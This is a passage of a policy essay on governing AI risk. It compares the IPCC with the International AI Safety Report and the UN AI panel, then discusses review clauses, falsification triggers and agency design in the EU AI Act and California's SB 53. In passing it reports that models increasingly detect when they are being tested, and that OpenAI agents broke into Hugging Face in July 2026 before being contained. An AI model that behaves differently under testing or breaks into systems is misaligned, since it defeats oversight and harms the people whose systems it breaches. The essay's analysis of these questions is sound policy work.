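In return, a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dispute the science later, though it can still try. In December 2018, two months after governments had approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report.

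That same report helped to change British law. Within days of its publication, ministers asked their climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in June 2019 Parliament raised the required cut in emissions by 2050 from 80 to 100 per cent, changing only the number. Governments had requested the report at the Paris conference in 2015, after small island states pressed for a stricter limit. Letting governments choose the questions therefore doesn't always protect the existing framing, at least when those with the most to lose help choose them.

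The IPCC is also slow. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC's assessment cycles take six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI report that took six years would describe systems that are no longer used.

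### The report that began at Bletchley

Governments at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a scientific report in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government's AI institute hosts part of the secretariat. Seventy-five experts wrote the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which came out six months later. Advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN helped shape its scope, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

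The report covers only general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, because this type of AI had advanced particularly fast. That scope leaves out a lot, including much of the hiring software that New York City regulates. This software does only one job, so the report doesn't cover it, however biased it is.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), kept the restriction and the same basic list of risks. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has a much shorter list.

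| Category | May 2024 and January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks | Crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable products, bias, loss of control | Unreliable products, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, global AI divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |
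| Number of headings | 13 | 8 |

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where scientists understand least. They cite the emphasis on frontier risks in the declaration that governments issued after the Bletchley summit, and say the new scope complements the UN's panel. They don't claim that bias or privacy risks turned out to be less serious.

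The February edition contains evidence against more than one regime's assumptions. It reported that improvements increasingly came from post-training, which weakens the case for compute thresholds. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so a test before release could miss a dangerous ability. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. AI had shown no effect on overall employment yet, though demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

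Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, much like the one Collingridge described in 1980.

### A UN panel that can't study military AI

In August 2025 UN member states created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by adopting the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The General Assembly asked for one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with shorter thematic briefs when the panel considers them necessary. The panel synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can study any kind of non-military AI, while the Safety Report is limited to certain kinds.

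The military exclusion became broader during the negotiations. In an early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the word "non-military" described only an earlier agreement on digital cooperation. The next draft excluded military AI from the resolution, and by the draft of 17 July 2025 the exclusion also covered the panel's activities. The final text kept that wording.

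A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI in turn. The two exclusions don't separate the technology cleanly, because armies now use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. The panel can assess how often such a model makes things up, but not what happens when an officer relies on it to choose a target. Neither the panel nor the diplomats in Geneva cover most targeting software, the panel because it is military and the diplomats because it isn't a weapon.

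The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. At most two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join. All must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call and a review by three UN bodies, the Inquirer reports. The General Assembly approved his list overwhelmingly in February 2026 over strong objections from the United States, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. An American diplomat called the selection opaque and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian states might influence.

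Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recounts that they wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and that rich countries fiercely opposed this. Nearly everyone in the negotiations agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Oweke's account may favour the developing countries, but the companies' presence is a matter of public record.

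On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. It covers several subjects that the Safety Report had dropped, including human rights and the environment, as well as child safety and the uneven distribution of AI. For example, the United States accounts for 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China for 15 per cent. Most countries therefore depend on systems they can't inspect or fully adapt. But the report is still mainly about general-purpose AI, so neither panel has concentrated on the single-purpose software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers.

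### How the panels dealt with the July break-ins

The Safety Report considered only evidence published before December 2025. It defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February it said that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later.

The UN panel responded with its first thematic brief on 21 September, about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The panel defines loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. OpenAI eventually contained its agents, so the July attack probably doesn't meet the narrower definition, but it arguably meets the panel's. Bengio leads both efforts. An official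 who read the two documents in order might think the evidence had changed more than it had.

The brief also called for governance to cover what agents do as well as the models behind them. On the four-level scale, this would change the category that the rules regulate. The brief shows that a panel can quickly propose a fairly deep correction, but this panel had little data of its own. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* gives figures from the brief that match those METR had published in August.

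The IPCC doesn't collect data either, but it can use decades of measurements from public weather stations and satellites. The most important data on frontier AI belong to the companies that build it, and the UN panel can't demand them. The EU AI Act's scientific panel can at least ask the European Commission to request information from a developer. METR's inquiry supplied the missing information this time. If a company kept such an incident quiet, the UN panel would have no evidence of it to synthesise.

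### Has either panel changed a rule?

No legislature or regulator appears to have changed a rule because of either panel's findings. The clearest missed opportunity concerns compute. In the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had made large gains partly by using more compute at inference. California and New York later adopted their training-compute thresholds. Legislators had other reasons to keep compute as a measure, but the report doesn't seem to have had much influence on their decision.

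The most plausible cases of influence involve people more than documents. Rishi Bommasani helped write all three editions of the Safety Report and was a lead author of the California report that preceded SB 53. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2024 and 2025. The code names four risks that developers of the largest models have to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report has a heading for each, though its weapons heading covers only biological and chemical weapons.

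Haas would expect a pattern like this, but it doesn't prove that the Safety Report caused anything, because the same experts could have brought the same views to each document. California's law and the EU code both build on the idea that danger comes from frontier models, and the experts seem to have spread a framing that already existed.

On the day the UN panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control and pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. Diplomats would have negotiated the declaration beforehand, so the brief probably didn't cause it, though both responded to that summer's events. The declaration also doesn't set any rules. The panel first met in March 2026, so it would be unfair to expect more from it, but three years have passed since the Bletchley summit.

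Even an ignored panel can make a regime's resistance easier to identify, because historians otherwise have to work out from memos what the regime's experts knew. When the preliminary report came out, Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). The report's release date establishes when governments were told about anything it covers.

### Inherited framings and new ones

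A panel may also make a founding theory harder to change by giving it scientific authority. The Safety Report is a possible example. It covered bias, privacy and the environment in two editions, then dropped them, citing the Bletchley Declaration, which moved it closer to the founders' framing. Britain's AI institute had dropped bias from its own work a year earlier, and its staff help to run the report's secretariat. Nothing suggests that they influenced the decision, and sharing the work with the UN panel was a sensible reason for it. The report also added human autonomy, which covers dependence on AI companions and has little to do with the dangers that the declaration emphasised. But a minister who reads only the Safety Report will no longer find a section on discrimination.

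Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, accuses the UN panel of creating a misleading frame of its own. The panel describes AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio objects that this leaves out the people who build and train them, and he expects policies based on the report to do the same. His criticism of the wording is fair, but the rest of the report weakens his case. It covers in some detail how few companies build the leading models, and he himself quotes a passage that attributes harm to decisions about design and deployment. Lawmakers can also use the report without adopting its definition of AI systems.

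The IPCC shows how a new framing can develop without anyone intending it. *Betting on Negative Emissions* (Fuss et al., 2014) pointed out that in the IPCC's 2014 assessment, 101 of the 116 scenarios most consistent with keeping warming below 2°C assumed that people would eventually remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. Most relied on growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which nobody had done at close to the necessary scale. Critics complained that this made an unproven technology look like a normal part of climate policy, but the IPCC had summarised the published models accurately. A panel that only synthesises research will usually share the researchers' assumptions, and many AI researchers work for the developers.

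### One panel or several?

A second panel can catch what the first one misses if the two don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a hazard. If their errors are independent, both overlook it 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 20 per cent (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7), so adding the second panel reduces the chance of overlooking the hazard by only about a third.

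The Safety Report and the UN panel are not independent of each other. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, have also contributed to the Safety Report, and both draw on much the same research. But the UN panel also has members from other fields, such as its co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, and its members don't all talk about AI in the same way. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that several of them warned against apocalyptic language about AI on the day the brief on loss of control came out. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate.

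The drawback of competition is that governments and companies can pick the panel they prefer. Since 2008 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes climate regulation, has published reports from a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", which disputes the IPCC's conclusions. Few climate scientists take these reports seriously, but politicians could cite them. A single panel makes it harder to choose convenient findings, and officials don't have to judge which scientists to believe.

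Panels that study different subjects seem more useful than rival panels that study the same one. In 2021 fifty scientists selected by the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, warned that planting energy crops across very large areas would damage ecosystems. Many of the 2014 scenarios had relied on this technology, and the warning came when biodiversity experts joined the discussion. No government has proposed an equivalent for AI, which would be a panel of labour lawyers, civil rights investigators and military targeting specialists that could study single-purpose and military software.

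## Can a law be written to revise its own theory of risk?

Legislators can ignore a scientific panel, but they could also bind themselves in advance by writing a duty to reconsider into the law. One tool for this is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of hazards that the law doesn't yet cover. Another is delegated updating, which lets an executive body change technical parts of a law without new legislation. A third is a falsification trigger, an observation named in advance that obliges a regulator to re-examine the theory of risk behind the law. The EU and California already use versions of delegated updating and periodic review, but no AI law seems to contain a falsification trigger.

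### Looking for hazards early

One of the best-documented scans is in conservation, where the Cambridge biologist William Sutherland has led a yearly search since 2009 for new threats and opportunities for wildlife. Scientists and practitioners each propose issues and score everyone's proposals for novelty and likely importance. They then discuss the highest-scoring ones, score them again and publish the top 15.

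Sutherland and his colleagues checked their first list a decade later, in *Ten Years On* (2019). Five of the 15 issues, including microplastics and synthetic meat, had clearly become more important. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. That is a respectable record, although they graded their own work, and a list of 15 can't show how many hazards they missed. Nobody had to act on the list. The United States banned plastic microbeads from some cosmetics in 2015, but campaigners had been pressing for that anyway.

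The EU's early warning system for new drugs does require the European Commission to respond to a risk assessment. Since 1997, national authorities have reported unfamiliar substances to the EU's drugs agency, which was monitoring more than 950 of them by the end of 2023. The agency can assess the risk of substances that raise concern. Under rules that took effect in 2018, if the Commission then decides not to add a substance to the EU's list of controlled drugs, it has six weeks to explain why to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

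The drug scanners look only for new drugs, so they can add to a list of banned drugs but are unlikely to question whether such a list is the right approach. Sutherland's group can raise almost any issue, but no official has to reply. A scan that could correct a law's founding theory would need both a similarly broad scope and a requirement that officials respond.

### What the European Commission can change alone

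The EU's AI Act gives the Commission several powers to update it. Article 7 lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses, which the Act groups into eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* reproduces the two conditions for adding a use. The use must be at least as risky as those already listed, and it must fall within one of the existing areas, so the Commission can't add a ninth. The Commission can also remove a use that is no longer high-risk, provided that this doesn't reduce overall protection.

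The compute threshold has its own amendment clause. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold and supplement the benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't specify what would make a change necessary or whether the threshold should go up or down, even though "shall" sounds like a duty. As of 27 July 2026, the text still set the threshold at 10^25 operations.

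Article 52, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the Commission a less noticed and perhaps more useful power to update the criteria it uses to designate individual models as a systemic risk. The Commission might, for example, add a model's record of breaking out of test environments. This would be a deeper change than adjusting a number because it would alter how the law recognises a dangerous model, but it would still apply only to general-purpose models.

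Parliament and the Council keep control over all these powers. Either can block a change within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, and either can revoke a power altogether, under the terms restated in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

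### Alerts from sixty experts

The Act also has a scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel "may" send an alert and the Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate, so both steps are optional. The EU responds more firmly when its drugs agency is worried about a drug.

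*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets any members of the panel start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but requires a majority, currently 31 of 60 members, to approve it. If they need information from a developer, the member leading the work must get the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. These requirements protect companies from careless accusations and trade secrets from exposure, but they also make it difficult for a minority with an unusual theory of risk to get the data that might prove it right.

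An alert concerns a single model, so it can change which models the rules cover but not the rules themselves. The panel also started late. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. The Commission announced the panel's members only around the beginning of June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), so nobody could send an alert for about ten of those twelve months.

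The AI Office was much quicker to use its enforcement powers. It gained them on 2 August and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. The office uses those requests to check whether companies follow the existing rules.

### The first yearly review

The European Commission's *Article 112* lists the reviews that the Act requires. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the high-risk uses and the banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider whether to add or extend areas of high-risk use. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must review the whole Act. Only this last review is clearly broad enough to cover the law's purpose, and it can lead only to a proposal for new legislation.

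The European Commission completed its first yearly review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database compiled mainly from news reports. The sample ended in May 2025, a year before the report was published.

Officials first sorted the incidents by how the law dealt with them. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About a tenth involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which the Act covers separately. Officials studied only about 30 per cent of the incidents, or roughly 1,100, in more detail.

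This is a sensible way to find missing entries in a list, but a poor way to test a theory of risk, because it sets aside incidents that the law doesn't recognise. Many of these were probably somebody else's responsibility, but the review combined incidents that another law covers with those that no law covers, so a reader can't tell how many are in the second group.

The Commission also consulted the public and received 547 responses. Slightly more than a tenth proposed new bans, and about a fifth proposed changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted people who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists. Most of the member states consulted wanted to wait, because much of the Act didn't apply yet. That was reasonable, but it means the Commission reviewed the need for corrections before anyone had much experience of the law.

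The Commission identified one likely gap, AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The existing ban on manipulative AI didn't cover these systems because they don't manipulate the victim into doing anything. The Commission flagged other subjects for monitoring.

Two of these subjects show how far the Commission's powers extend. Respondents complained that the high-risk list didn't clearly cover software that screens tenants. The Commission could probably add it, because access to essential services is already one of the eight areas. But the Commission found that most chatbots that offer emotional support fit none of the listed uses, and they don't clearly belong to any of the areas. If they turned out to be very harmful, the Commission would probably have to propose a new law.

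### What it took an ordinary law to change

While the Commission was finishing its review, Parliament and the Council were amending the Act by the usual legislative route. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, mainly to simplify compliance. Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July.

From December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems built to make the sexual images identified in the review, and systems that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. It also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside many products counts as high-risk. It largely moves AI in machinery to separate machinery rules and postpones most high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028. It doesn't amend the compute clause or the review clause.

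The yearly review may have helped justify the ban, since it came out four weeks before Parliament's vote and the Omnibus cites the review clause. But legislators were already working on the bill. Users of xAI's Grok had made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children that winter, and the public outcry probably mattered more than the review.

The legislators took less than eight months. A delegated change needs drafting, consultation and then a three-month wait, so it might not have been much faster. This weakens the usual argument that laws can't keep up because legislation is slow. Legislators moved quickly on a harm that almost everyone recognised, and on delays that many companies wanted. Other gaps may remain because nobody in power is pressing to close them.

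The Omnibus also created new delegated powers, one of which lets the Commission limit duties where another EU law gives at least equal protection. Delegated powers can therefore be used to narrow a law as well as broaden it. A regulator should be able to drop a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but these powers don't guarantee that protection will stay as strong.

### California's yearly question

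California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider new evidence and standards, and whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them. SB 53 gives the department no power to change the law, so legislators decide whether to act on its recommendations.

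The department could suggest replacing compute with another measure, which would change the category the law regulates. But the list doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the review won't cover whether the law targets the right harms. The instructions also keep the definitions focused on frontier models, which leaves out small models with dangerous abilities.

| Power | Who makes the change | Deepest level it can reach | Record |
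|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7, high-risk uses | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | List, within eight areas | Unused as of May 2026 |
| Article 51, compute threshold | Commission, with the same veto | Number, plus extra benchmarks | Threshold unchanged as of July 2026 |
| Article 90, panel alert | Commission decides whether to investigate | None, since it applies existing rules to one model | Panel appointed by June 2026 |
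| Article 112, periodic reviews | Parliament and the Council | Purpose, through new legislation | First yearly review in May 2026 |
| SB 53, yearly review | California's legislature | Category, through new legislation | First recommendations due January 2027 |

Officials acting alone cannot change a law's purpose, and they can change the category it regulates only to the limited extent that the criteria for individual models allow.

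### Naming the contrary evidence in advance

The reviews described so far happen on fixed dates, whatever the evidence. A falsification trigger would start one when a particular kind of evidence appeared. For a law based on training compute, it might read:

> If more than 25 per cent of the serious incidents recorded in a year involve models below the compute threshold, the regulator must publish, within six months, a review of whether training compute should still determine which models this law covers.

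Suppose the regulator records 20 serious incidents, and eight involve models below the threshold. That is 40 per cent, so the review becomes compulsory. The share must exceed 25 per cent, so six such incidents would also trigger the review but five would not.

A 25 per cent threshold balances the risk of needless reviews against the risk of missing a real problem. If small models really cause 15 per cent of serious incidents, and there are 20 incidents a year, chance alone would start a review in about one year in fifteen. If they cause 40 per cent, a review would start in about seven years out of eight. Those odds seem acceptable, because a false alarm leads only to a review. In a year with one incident, however, a single small model could bring the share to 100 per cent, so a better clause would combine incidents from several years or require a minimum number.

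The trigger fails completely if the regulator receives no reports of incidents involving small models. Under the EU Act, the duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose models applies only to those with systemic risk, which mostly means models above the threshold. In the example, the regulator would learn of the 12 incidents above the threshold and none of the eight below it. Models below the threshold would account for zero per cent of its recorded incidents, and the law would appear to target the right models. The agency in the monitoring model missed hazard B for the same reason.

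Partial reporting helps only if the regulator hears of at least five of the eight. If it hears of four, the share is 4 out of 16, exactly 25 per cent, and nothing happens.

The EU has part of a solution, because providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents whatever the size of the underlying model. Some of those reports will go straight to the AI Office. But the duties cover only listed uses, and a report about a hiring tool may not include the compute used to train the underlying model. A workable trigger would also need reports from outside the regulated companies, including from hospitals, insurers and victims, and a duty on developers to disclose training compute when an incident occurs.

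Even with full reporting, the share of incidents caused by small models can mislead. Suppose models above the threshold cause 12 incidents and small models below it cause three, or 20 per cent of the total. If the rules work and the 12 fall to four, the small models' share rises to 43 per cent, though the danger they pose hasn't changed. The regulator would then have to review its theory because the rules had worked. The share also doesn't measure severity, so the law would need a second trigger for any single disaster caused by a small model.

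People will also try to influence the count. A company could describe ten related break-ins as one incident, and a regulator that disliked reviews could define "serious" narrowly. Even honest people could disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face, which involved roughly 700 agents, was one incident or 700. An independent body should probably do the counting, under rules set before the year begins.

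Since 1991, American banking law has required regulators to restrict a bank, and eventually close it, when its capital falls below certain ratios. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that these triggers had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund after the financial crisis, partly because capital often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble. Triggers based on incident counts could have the same weakness, since the first serious incident with a new kind of system might be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent.

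A trigger can also test only the alternatives its drafters thought of. The break-ins of July 2026 would not have set off the trigger on small models, because they probably involved models above the threshold. A law based on misuse would need a different trigger, such as the share of incidents without a malicious user. A more general trigger could count serious incidents that no existing law covers, but the Commission would first have to separate these from other incidents, and it didn't do so in its first review.

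### How planned revision has worked elsewhere

In a 2010 survey of American environmental, health and safety regulation, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found only a handful of clear cases of "planned adaptation", in which a programme commits in advance to re-examining its rules and gathers new knowledge for that purpose. This is evidence that few legislators choose the approach, but it doesn't show that the approach fails when they do.

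Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review each of its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The first standard for particles, from 1971, covered airborne dust in general. In 1987 the EPA replaced it with a standard for particles small enough to breathe deep into the lungs, and in 1997 it added one for still finer particles, after studies linked them to early deaths. These changes are the closest precedent for replacing training compute with a better measure, because the EPA kept the same purpose but changed what it measured as it learned more about what caused the harm.

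The EPA rarely kept to the schedule. Between 1980 and 2020, it faced nine deadlines to review the particle standards and completed five reviews. It finished the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association sued and a court set a date. The duty to review was therefore useful largely because outsiders could enforce it.

In their work on adaptive regulation, Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener distinguish revisions that officials choose to make from adjustments that happen automatically under a formula. Automatic adjustments are hard to block, but someone has to know in advance what should change and by how much. Officials who can choose when to revise can respond to surprises, but they can also do nothing. The trigger proposed above combines the two approaches by starting the review automatically and letting people decide the outcome. That seems right for revising a theory of risk, since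 a formula couldn't produce a new theory.

A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law or agency ends on a set date unless they renew it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in a survey that twelve states had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and often saved little money.

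Legislators often renew expiring laws without much reconsideration. Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, by contrast, expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, not because a review had found it useless. A sunset clause also makes it easy for a new majority to end a law that its opponents passed. An AI law with a sunset clause might lapse while its theory of risk was still correct, just as Colorado dropped its duty of care without refuting the theory behind it.

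### Who should decide what a law is for?

The Commission can't change the purpose of the AI Act because the EU's treaties allow legislators to delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that political choices belong to the legislature. Evidence that hiring software rejects one group more often than another, or that small models can break into networks, can't determine how much a society should spend on preventing each problem, or whether a company should have to remove the disparity. If unelected officials could change those choices, voters would have little control over the law, and companies would find it hard to plan.

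But legislators can let another body decide whether to raise a question and still settle it themselves. They could require the Commission to publish either a proposal or its reasons for not making one, as the drug rules do, and then vote. A later legislature could still repeal the requirement, but it would have to do so openly.

Officials can still ignore the duty. EU law gave the Commission until December 2013 to set criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in pesticides and in similar products used outside farming. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015. The criteria came in September 2017, almost four years late. Sweden could win because the law set a date. A government trying to enforce Article 51, which sets no date, would first have to persuade a court that changing the compute threshold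 had become "necessary".

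## When is a single theory the better choice?

A duty to reconsider a law takes time that officials could spend enforcing it. A regulator with one danger to prevent may also do that job better than a regulator with six, and some laws pass only because everyone can picture the danger. Legislators can therefore have good reasons to choose a narrow founding theory, even if they know it leaves things out.

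### The inspector who stopped looking

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should pay someone with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill students for the test and neglect curiosity and writing. In the model, pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work, so a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the others. A fixed salary can then be the best contract, even if the employer has a good measure of one task.

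A hypothetical example shows how this applies to AI. An inspector works 40 hours a week and spends 32 of them on eight bias audits. In the other eight hours she reads complaints and court filings to look for harms the audits don't cover, and she finds a serious one about every six months. Then her agency introduces a bonus of $50 per audit. Reading complaints now costs her $100 a week in lost bonuses, so she stops and completes ten audits instead. The agency's records show a 25 per cent rise in output. Over six months the agency gains 52 audits, but its records can't show the serious harm she would probably have found.

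Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting such work between people, with the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The agency could pay one inspector per audit and give a colleague a fixed salary to read complaints.

In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies the same reasoning to US federal agencies, which Congress can reward with larger budgets or punish with unpleasant hearings. He concludes that an agency tends to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and gets in the way of its other goals. This can happen even if its officials want what Congress wants and no industry has captured them. The Forest Service, for example, has to produce timber, which is easy to count, and protect rare animals, which are hard even to find.

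Work toward one goal can also advance another, and Biber expects an agency to do better when its goals are complementary in this way. Preventing misuse and preventing loss of control seem to be complementary goals, because the same cyber tests are relevant to both. Checking hiring software for bias requires applicants' records and employment lawyers, so it would mostly compete with those tests for money.

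This argument supports separate jobs, not a government with only one theory of risk. If nobody else reads the complaints, a narrow agency misses the same harms as the inspector with the bonus. Biber suggests that a second agency could defend the neglected goal by commenting on the first agency's decisions or having the power to block them. Comments take little effort but are easy to ignore, while a power to block works better but leads to more litigation.

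### Clear goals and the votes to pass them

Vague goals tend to go with weaker performance. *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) compared agencies using a 2000 survey of federal employees. Agencies scored lower on management, customer service, productivity and quality of work if their goals were hard to turn into specific instructions or if progress was hard to judge. Agencies with unclear priorities among several goals also scored lower on management, but less consistently on the other measures. The study is therefore stronger evidence against vague goals than against having many goals. Its findings are also only correlations, and agencies with difficult jobs may get both vaguer goals and lower ratings.

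*Goal Ambiguity, Management, and Performance in U.S. Nursing Homes* found that management improved the quality of care less when administrators reported unclear goals and pursued many priorities.

A clear danger also makes it easier to pass a law. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. He traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo against chemical weapons largely to the trenches of the First World War.

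American drug law changed in a similar way. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices. In July 1962 Americans learned how narrowly they had avoided thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a drug law that October. Its best-known provision required companies to prove that new drugs work, although thalidomide's problem was safety. Legislators can use a vivid danger to pass a law that covers more than that danger.

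However, a coalition that forms around a danger may not last. Chesterman points out that within two years of the Bletchley summit, the British and American safety institutes had new names and the summit series had turned to "AI Action".

### One body, several bodies or a general duty

Legislators who want to cover several dangers can assign them all to one body or leave each to a separate regime. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares these options at the international level. A single body has more power and spares poor countries from sending delegates to a dozen meetings. It can also prevent contradictions between regimes, such as the ozone treaty encouraging the use of HFCs, which warm the climate.

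Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut, though they also negotiated over services and patents. Cihon and colleagues worry most about a badly designed central body that survives and blocks better ones, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". They find that lobbyists could exploit either arrangement. A central body gives them a single target, while a scattered system favours powerful governments and companies because only they can send people to every meeting.

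More recent work mostly favours several bodies over one. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls consolidation premature and argues that overlapping efforts serve as natural experiments and as backups for one another. As with scientific panels, though, backups help less if they all think alike, and the bodies may be less varied than their number suggests.

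Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored 15 international AI bodies and agreements, including WAICO, which China proposed in 2025. Each gained points for emphasising sovereignty, development and openness, and lost points for emphasising rights and safety. All eight Western-led ones scored below zero, while WAICO scored +2. But the index adds rights and safety together, so a body concerned about biased software can get the same score as one concerned about losing control of AI.

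A third option is a general duty of safety with narrow rules beneath it, as in workplace law. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and separate regulations deal with particular hazards such as asbestos. America's Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

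A general duty covers hazards that nobody listed, but it is hard to enforce. The US workplace safety agency had no specific rule on heat when a roofer collapsed on a hot day in 2012 and later died, so it cited his employer under the general duty. In 2019 a review commission dismissed the citation because the agency had not proved that a hazard existed or that the company had neglected a feasible precaution. Broad wording can also cover too much. Chesterman notes that the US hacking law, read literally, made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail.

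Narrow rules make a general duty more predictable, but legislators have to decide how much legal protection companies gain by following them. If passing a bias audit proves that an employer took care, the employer has no duty beyond what the audit measures. But employers have little reason to pay for an audit that gives them no protection. A sensible compromise would be to treat passing as evidence of care only for the harms the audit tests for.

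### One hiring agent under three laws

Suppose a software company builds a hiring agent on a large general-purpose model. An employer in New York City uses the agent to score applications and check references for jobs open to people in New York and Colorado. The employer gives the agent's score more weight than any other factor. The model's developer is large enough to have the heavier duties under California's SB 53.

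| What goes wrong | New York City's audit law | Colorado's act, from 2027 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
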